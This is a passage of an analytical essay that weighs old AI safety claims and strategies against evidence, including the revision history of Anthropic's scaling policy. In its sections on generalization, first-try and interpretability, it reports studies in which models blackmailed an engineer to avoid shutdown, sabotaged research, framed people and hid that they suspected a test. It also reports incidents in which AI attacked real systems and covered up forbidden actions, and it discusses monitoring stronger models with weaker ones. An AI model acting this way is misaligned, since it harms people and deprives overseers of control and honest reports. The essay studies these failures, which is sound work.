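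Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, shows that shrinkage does not justify rejecting every extravagant promise. A mugger offers Pascal an immense reward for his wallet, and Pascal multiplies the reward by the tiny probability that the mugger is honest. His friend Arnauld suggests planning for mistakes in that probability. Suppose half of muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The average chance is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. When he guesses 1 in 10¹⁶, he should halve it, but an offer that was 100 times better than break-even before the halving still looks worth taking.

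When Pascal guesses the lower figure, he should multiply it by about 5,000, since it is probably too low. Shrinkage raises surprisingly low estimates as well as reducing high ones. So when an argument concludes that a respected line of research is nearly worthless, its estimate of the research's value should be raised.

Ord's more basic objection was that Karnofsky was criticising bad calculations, not expected value itself. A correct expected value calculation already includes the prior, so it needs no further adjustment. This is right in principle, and it is also a reason not to discount twice. If Dai had already toned down his conclusion to allow for his own errors, a reader who applied the full discount again would discount it too much.

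But few arguments come with that work done. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the disagreement was practical. He thought that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are usually misleading because they are so hard to do well. He considered heuristics and intuition often more reliable.

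### Many weak considerations or one strong argument

Karnofsky's 2014 post contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. In what he calls sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of the very uncertain ones, however dramatic their conclusions.

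His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the space charity by 95% for speculation, 75% for organisational problems, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. Together they divide the estimate by 8,000, but if the number of future lives is large enough, it still exceeds the estimate for vaccines. A cluster thinker counts that result as one weak point in favour of the space charity, and probably chooses the vaccines because several more robust considerations support them.

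Dai's argument requires that leaders delay releases over legible problems, that refusal training shortens those delays, and that safety researchers would make good use of the lost time. It fails if any of these is false. If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%, although each step looks likely. Any required step missing from this list would lower that further.

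Several weak arguments can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the researcher starts at 20% and finds five independent reasons to agree with Dai, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises her probability to 65%. If all five rest on the same assumption about how companies behave, they are really one reason, and her probability should rise only to 27%. People in a small field read the same posts and talk to one another, so their reasons may overlap a lot. People can also easily invent weak arguments for a conclusion they already like.

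GiveWell also gives the case for following one strong argument. In some scientific and engineering problems, each step is understood well enough to rely on a single chain of reasoning. New ideas usually begin as one line of reasoning that conflicts with expert opinion, and people who always defer to what is normal will miss them. Karnofsky writes that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important. These included the views of people concerned with the long-term future on which global catastrophes to worry about most. The ideas had seemed naive to him, but their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he realised.

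He concluded that the world needs more sequence thinking, although he usually prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between options. He would use a single chain of reasoning to investigate and discuss an idea, then weigh it against other perspectives before acting. Under that approach, the researcher could spend a month working through Dai's argument without yet leaving her job.

Karnofsky says he may see no problem with someone's reasoning and still give it little weight. To change his mind, they would have to make the argument less uncertain. Dai's argument would be less uncertain if there were evidence of real release delays, or if the same conclusion followed from premises that do not depend on delays.

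## AI safety claims tested by building and studying models

Much early writing on AI safety came before there were relevant systems to study. Researchers can now use large language models to test several old and influential claims. These tests are incomplete, since most of the claims were about AI far more capable than people, but they have changed what many researchers work on.

### Understanding values and caring about them

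MIRI's researchers argued for years that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down for a machine. In their 2017 research agenda, they called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to set out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine could read. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

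The agenda's answer was value learning. Nobody can program a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples, and MIRI hoped a system could learn people's preferences in a similar way. MIRI's researchers seem not to have expected much help from machines that understand language, because they thought such machines would arrive only shortly before AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied "Well said" to a commenter who wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

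Leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, according to *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in those games would teach it what people care about.

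Language models learn from human writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He thought this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to get a usable function out of an AI that scores any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. A designer could, at least in principle, have another system pursue the outcomes it scores highly. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values. That is a separate question, because an AI can understand them and still lie about them or say nothing.

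MIRI's researchers reply that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values. The title of an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows but doesn't care", became shorthand for this position. Soares has written that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is the smaller part.

The 2017 agenda supports both sides. It warns that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. MIRI gives the same reply today, so it did not invent that reply after GPT-4. But the agenda calls it implausible to write out the goals, and Barnett says this difficulty has eased. He also points out that Bensinger's essay is about an AI that faithfully pursues the flawed function its programmers gave it, so the difficulty in that case is writing the function.

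Another defence is that a very powerful AI would need a much more exact function than an ordinary person could provide. An AI that searches enormous numbers of possible actions for the highest score may find a bizarre action that the function rates too highly. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions do not rule this out. Barnett considers the standard unfair because Yudkowsky's own essay about a badly worded wish described the target as the judgements "you would make", which fit inside a human brain.

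MIRI's claim is best labelled "contested", because the two sides disagree about what it was. Bensinger conceded a related point, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. The cruder claim, that AI would be unable to grasp human values at all, has turned out to be wrong, but critics attribute it to MIRI more often than MIRI's writings justify.

Even if the history remains unsettled, a project that aims only to give an AI a rough description of ordinary human preferences is worth less than it looked in 2016, because language models learn one from their training text. Getting a model to act on that description in every situation remains difficult.

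### One try or many

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 post on "AGI ruin" that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough for a failure to kill everyone. The standard he set was short of perfection. It was an AI that would reliably avoid killing literally everyone, and he called even this "an overly large ask that we are not on course to get".

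People often combined this claim with a forecast that AI would improve in a sudden jump. One suggested cause was an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. If the jump were large enough, researchers would have studied only systems too weak to learn much from before they faced one they could not correct. Fixing the faults of weak models would then be poor preparation, and researchers would need a method they had good reason to trust in advance.

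Progress has so far been more gradual. Several companies release a series of models, and researchers can study the faults of one before training the next. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. His reasons are that new models need enormous capital, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been very smooth.

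David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. At the midpoints of these ranges, his odds fell from about 9:11 to about 1:14. By Bayes' rule, justifying that change requires evidence about 12 times as probable if AI does not cause extinction as if it does. Nobody can check whether his evidence was that strong, but the required ratio is far above the range of 1–2 that persuasion experiments found for hearing an argument.

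Researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave in some way, so that they can test whether a proposed remedy works. They call these model organisms, after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology. Other researchers use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic versions of this had worked better than he expected.

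Defenders of the first-try claim reply that none of this is the critical try. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models "aren't really superhuman yet". Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models far exceed human ability. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned" to him, but he remained very worried about future ones.

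Ngo has a different objection, that the engineering now common in alignment gives little reason to expect success with superintelligence. He says the field once treated alignment as a scientific problem and now mostly improves existing systems step by step. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to track the company's progress was to use its model, Claude, and see how aligned it was. A fix found by trial and error may work only where it was tried, whereas scientific theories sometimes apply far beyond the cases that inspired them.

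More recent events fit both views. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers at Anthropic, where Lindsey works, investigated these incidents and looked for the causes. This is the cycle of failure and repair that optimists describe. But Anthropic admits in its alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents that the audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company could learn from the failure because it was survivable, but it found out that it was survivable only afterwards.

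The first-try claim is also labelled "contested", because people disagree about which attempt counts as the first. If the claim covers every capable AI, the record since GPT-4 is strong evidence against it. If it covers only the first AI that could take control from people, nobody has made that attempt yet. The forecast of a sudden jump has done worse, but the first-try claim could hold without one. Capabilities could rise smoothly until an AI can deceive and defeat its overseers, and people would still get only one chance at that point. How much earlier practice would help depends on whether alignment methods that work below that point also work above it.

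### Theory before engineering

MIRI responded to the danger of having only one try by starting with mathematics. The 2017 agenda discussed a "highly-reliable, error-tolerant agent design", where an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. It warned that even this design would not guarantee a good result, because the agent might still have the wrong goals. Yudkowsky compared the theory he wanted to Newton's mechanics, which engineers needed before they could aim a rocket at the Moon, however much they had practiced with fireworks. The comparison shows how confident he was that theory had to come first.

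MIRI's researchers and their collaborators therefore worked on idealised reasoning rather than the AI systems of the day. They showed, for example, how computer programs that can prove facts about one another could cooperate, and how a logical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A professor of logic told Ngo that the second result belonged in every logic textbook.

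Karnofsky funded AI safety through the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Ngo, it gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, compared with nearly $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. The foundation's programme officer explained that theoretical work on agents had not won much support among AI researchers.

Companies then built powerful AI without the theory. In 2016 it was an open question whether AGI would require new insight into the nature of intelligence. On the view known as "prosaic AGI", engineers could build it by enlarging and refining existing methods. Ngo, who now works on the theory of agents, says events have vindicated the prosaic view as a prediction. He writes that AGI is much closer and "we haven't learned any fundamentally new things about intelligence in the process".

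This does not refute MIRI's claim, which was about what people need in order to build such systems safely. A contributor whose work led to the main result about cooperating programs has given more damaging testimony. He sees little connection between the theory of agents and the alignment of the AI that companies are now developing. He calls the subject extremely fun as mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

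Ngo replies that people always find it hard to imagine a simple theory of a messy subject before someone discovers it. Before Newton, few would have guessed that so much of physics would follow from a handful of short laws, or before Darwin, that evolution could explain the variety of life. Ngo also argues that very few people have seriously looked for a comparable theory of intelligence, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

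Critics of theory-first research prefer the example of the steam engine, which came more than a century before the science of thermodynamics. Engineers' measurements of working engines helped scientists build the theory. But one of Ngo's readers pointed out that James Watt's improved engine relied on his friend Joseph Black's research into heat, so in that case theory and engineering advanced together, with neither clearly coming first. AI engineering is now so far ahead of theory that anyone who wants a theory of intelligence has plenty of working systems to measure.

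The plan and the premise behind it need separate scores, because the plan can fail even if the premise is true. The plan was to have the theory ready before anyone built powerful AI, and it has had no effect on the models people use today. The premise was that nobody can safely build an AI far beyond human ability without such a theory, and no experiment has tested that.

Ngo also says in the plan's favour that it did little harm when it failed, because theorems about idealised agents did little to speed up AI. If so, researchers who chose theory mostly just failed to achieve the benefit they hoped for, whereas those who developed RLHF may also have hastened the dangers they wanted to prevent. Some of his readers doubt that theory is so harmless. One noted that the mathematics of rational choice helped to make "reward" a meaningful concept, and so may have helped researchers develop the trial-and-error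 training that AI companies use.

### Taking the network apart

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, the web of simulated neurons that makes up a language model. Training adjusts the connections between the neurons, and nobody designs them one by one. But because the network is on a computer, researchers can inspect every neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the resulting hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them.

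Lindsey describes the original agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team as "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". A team can pursue an ambitious aim without thinking it likely to succeed, but its members did put a great deal of work into this one, as did many others. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this approach.

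Much of the effort went into a tool called a sparse autoencoder. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so examining the numbers one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will match a concept that a person can name, such as a city or a kind of insult.

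In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the ones in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The team then gave less priority to sparse autoencoder research.

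That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change of direction. The team would move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and toward problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, and would use experiments to measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic wanted to know how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. Researchers used a technique called steering to push the model's activations away from the pattern associated with that suspicion. A simple form of steering worked better than more complex methods and did not require a full account of the network.

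The detection result is limited evidence because training a linear probe requires labelled examples of the target, while sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they might reveal things nobody had thought to look for. An experiment in Anthropic's work on auditing hidden objectives comes closer to testing whether they can. One group trained a model to pursue a secret goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or training data. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders helped.

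Interpretability researchers have since built tools that do not aim for a complete explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's activations in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to contain real information about the activations. They may still mislead a human reader, because training does not directly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret.

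Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who read only the model's written answers would have missed these cases. The researchers confirmed them with other methods.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail. He attributes the change mainly to new needs. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the written reasoning may catch less. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

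Full reverse-engineering may still be possible. Two teams have changed their priorities, which can reflect urgency or fashion as well as evidence. A commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement objected that the most important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. If so, demanding results within 18 months will tend to exclude the research most likely to transform the field.

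The evidence fits "holds but smaller". Looking inside models does help people find faults in them, which was the main reason for the work. So far, the benefit has come from partial and often simple methods, and engineers are still far from being able to take a network apart and correct it piece by piece. A researcher who joined the field in 2020 to make AI safer was right about the direction, but may have spent years on a tool that could perform worse than a weighted sum.

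### Does alignment training carry over?

Both the first-try dispute and the value dispute depend on how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Developers cannot train a model on every possible situation, so they need good behaviour in the training examples to carry over to new ones, which researchers call generalization. In 2026, two groups at Anthropic published evidence about generalization that supports different conclusions.

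In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why, in tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these tests they acted on their own and used tools such as email. The researchers concluded that what the models learned from conversations had not fully carried over to this kind of work.

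The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training set sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
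| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test barely improved the model's behaviour. The last row is more encouraging. In that training data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, which is unlike an AI deciding whether to blackmail someone. The training still improved behaviour on the test, with about 1/28 as much data as the larger set of dilemmas. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

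The researchers also trained a model on material even less like the tests, namely documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

The same paper contains evidence of poor generalization. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a problem the blackmail test alone would not have revealed. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was specific to the Claude character.

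Lindsey is more pessimistic overall, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because "often" leaves room for methods that work. Kutasov and colleagues chose examples of techniques that had worked surprisingly well, so their results are better evidence of what good training can achieve than of how training usually turns out. Lindsey describes the usual outcome, but his team investigates failures and therefore sees many of them.

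In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found encouraging results across a wider range of faults. They had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, all ten faults were well known and had public tests. The worrying faults are those nobody has thought to measure, and Anthropic's audits missed one of these before the cybersecurity incidents.

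After the incidents, Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in its model Claude Mythos 5 and could not find a single one. It found that such reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suspects that improved training is the reason. If that is right, it would be good evidence of generalization, but the models also differ in many other ways.

Developers also cannot safely collect failures from situations where an AI really could break free of human control. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes these situations from "safe inputs", on which developers can test and correct a model. They have to rely on good behaviour generalizing from safe inputs to the dangerous situations. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

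It is therefore too early to give the claim any of the five labels. "Alignment training carries over" is too vague to score, because the answer depends on the training and on how different the new situation is. A more useful version would name a training method and a model, and predict how often the model will misbehave in situations that outsiders choose after training. The model would also have to believe those situations were real, which is hard to confirm because the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that a model can suspect a test without saying so.

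## AI safety plans tested by what companies and governments did

Researchers can test whether extra training reduces blackmail by giving it to one of two copies of a model and comparing them. Nobody can test a plan for the whole field this way. The trial that overturned decades of advice about hormones compared two groups of women, but nobody can observe what would have happened if people worried about AI had stayed out of AI companies.

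Events can still provide a weaker test of a plan, because most plans depend on intermediate steps, such as a company pausing when its models become dangerous, and anyone can check whether those steps happened. But we can only guess whether the world would have been worse off without the plan. This limits what we can conclude about four beliefs that shaped much of AI safety over the past decade: that faster progress now means slower progress later, that careful people should work inside AI companies, that voluntary commitments would buy time, and that governments would do little.

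### Faster now, slower later

According to the overhang argument, speeding up AI today can make its later development slower and safer. If people neglect a cheap way to improve AI, the possible improvements accumulate. When investors eventually notice, they make all the easy ones at once, and AI improves abruptly when it is already powerful. Making those improvements early leaves fewer to make later.

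Paul Christiano made this case most carefully in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which discussed language model agents, meaning language models set up to carry out long, multi-step tasks. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he argued that if they were spending only millions on agents, that neglect was "dry tinder". He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

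He also thought a later day is worth more, because researchers will be able to study failures in systems like the ones they fear, and because governments respond to what AI can do. He guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is about twice as useful for technical work as a day now, and often much more. If speeding up by one day now means regaining a fraction c of that day later, and a later day is worth v present days, the net value is c × v − 1 present days.

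| Share of the day that comes back (c) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

Christiano's central guesses work out to exactly zero, and he called himself ambivalent. He was defending publishing information about what agents can do, and he strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

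The last row is for inputs that also speed up later progress, and Christiano put computer hardware there. He noted that c must average zero across all inputs, since speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Suppose software and hardware are the only inputs and matter equally. If c is 0.5 for software, it must be −0.5 for hardware. When v is 2, the net values are 0 and −2, which average −1. The average is −1 for any v, so the argument can justify speeding up some inputs but never all of them.

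Richard Ngo complains in *What just happened?* that people in AI safety, between them, defended speeding up almost everything. Some defended better algorithms, and others defended more investment, public awareness, visas for AI researchers or a European AI project. Each assumed that something else would hold progress back later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on.

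Ngo gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. That argument makes sense only if the supply of chips grows slowly, but Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories.

Hardware was the most plausible limit. Christiano had pointed out that buying every available chip would give AI companies one quick boost, after which manufacturers would have to make more chips and then build new factories. But companies have spent heavily to remove that limit. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital spending now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

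Progress has not visibly slowed either. *Have we already lost?*, a series of forum posts from April 2026, notes that the length of task AI can complete has kept growing exponentially, perhaps faster than before. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. If AI can speed up its own development without much new hardware, saving up fewer improvements for later gives little protection.

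None of this shows what would have happened if people had held back. Investment might have started later, from a lower base, and risen even more steeply. Christiano thinks the world would be safer if somebody had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012 on a large number of worse computers, because the next steps would then have been very expensive. A slowdown could still come if electricity or chip factories run short.

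The broad version of the argument, that speeding up AI in general buys time later, is best labelled "comes to nothing". It fails on Christiano's own arithmetic, and the predicted slowdown has not appeared. His narrower claim about agents is harder to score, because a gain of half a day would be too small to see in the record.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gave a second reason to welcome agents: people could read and check each step. A commenter replied at the time that companies would probably train whole systems by trial and error instead, which would make their reasoning harder to inspect. Recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which supports the commenter's prediction so far.

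### Working inside the companies

Many people who feared advanced AI joined, funded or founded the companies building it, hoping to advance safety more than capabilities. One reason was that the most interesting failures appear only in the largest models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had consistently found work with frontier models essential to developing new ways of reducing risk. Another reason was that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to do it.

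Christiano and others meant RLHF, the training method based on human preferences, as a first step. Human raters can't judge work they don't understand, so the plan was to go on to methods in which AI systems help people supervise more capable ones. According to Ngo, the researchers began with simple behaviour in toy environments and moved on to language models, but the more principled methods mostly never came.

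In 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who led the work, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project because they cared about alignment. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, where Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI, persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped start the company's first large language model in 2020, then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

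In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. He also thinks it drew attention because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Ngo's main evidence against this is OpenAI's comparison, in which raters preferred the much smaller model trained with RLHF. Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation organisation METR, told him that the comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the model was trained to please the same raters. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, instead cites Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in Bing in early 2023. Outsiders believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it was aggressive enough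 towards users that Habryka called it "economically unviable". But Sydney is only one product, and outsiders were guessing about how it was trained.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate the damage. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of total annual investment of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano was then probably happy to agree. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release.

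Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. The two agree that the release brought AGI closer, but their estimates differ by a factor of about five. Neither estimated how much the RLHF work improved safety.

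Christiano's other defence is that someone else would soon have developed RLHF, and a participant in the discussion named Schulman as the most likely person. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if others had argued for holding back. If two teams each build a dangerous product because the other would build it anyway, each is right that it could not prevent the product alone, but they could have prevented it by both holding back. Ngo thinks much of the field reasoned as these teams do, and calls the result a colossal failure of coordination.

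One of Ngo's readers offered a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, so people who worked on both would make more progress on capabilities whatever their motives or strategy. The reader added that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race toward it, and doubted that any feasible alternative would have produced a much better balance.

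This is a better defense of the people than of the plan, because anyone who works on two things and means to advance the harder one faster should expect trouble. But it makes the bad outcome weaker evidence of a bad decision. If every available plan would have led to much the same balance, the choice of plan mattered less than Ngo suggests.

A history based on published work will include far more people who sped up AI than people who chose not to. A member of one small research group told Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to think in writing. The group wrote none of this up and continued working on theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and got almost no credit for holding back.

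The largest unknown is when large language models would have arrived without these people. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj doubts anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars training such models, but admits it might all have happened anyway. Even Ngo rejects the idea that only OpenAI could have produced them, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

This claim is "contested", partly because its defenders have changed the standard. The original aim was to advance safety more than capabilities, and that has probably not happened. Many people now defend Anthropic by arguing that it does more for safety than whichever company would otherwise be in its place. That could be true even if the original aim failed, but it depends entirely on how a hypothetical company would have behaved, which nobody can observe. Irving, who later left to work for the British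 government, wrote that he thought the arguments for safety work in AI companies were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

### Buying time with voluntary commitments

According to *Have we already lost?*, many people in AI safety had a more definite plan by 2024. They would buy time, use it to develop AI that was useful for research but not too dangerous, and have that AI help solve the remaining problems. One commenter objected that this was the plan of one group of organisations, not of the whole field. The main way to buy time was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain abilities, and to stopping if the safeguards are not ready.

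Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment", aimed at disasters that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's interest in such policies. It said that perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) again described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

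Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, which makes the later history unusually easy to follow.

| Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commitment to pause or delay if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Commitment restated; tests due every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
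| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; Anthropic's own plans separated from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Oversight trust may request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |
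| 3.4 | July 2026 | Structure of version 3.0 kept |

Some early changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened rules that the company had found awkward. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between rounds of tests. Anthropic had finished one earlier round three days late, and it said the longer interval would prevent rushed work. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it to a model.

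Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, says the company cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safeguards it recommends for the industry. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company still makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

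People disagree about how firm the original promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. The post accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

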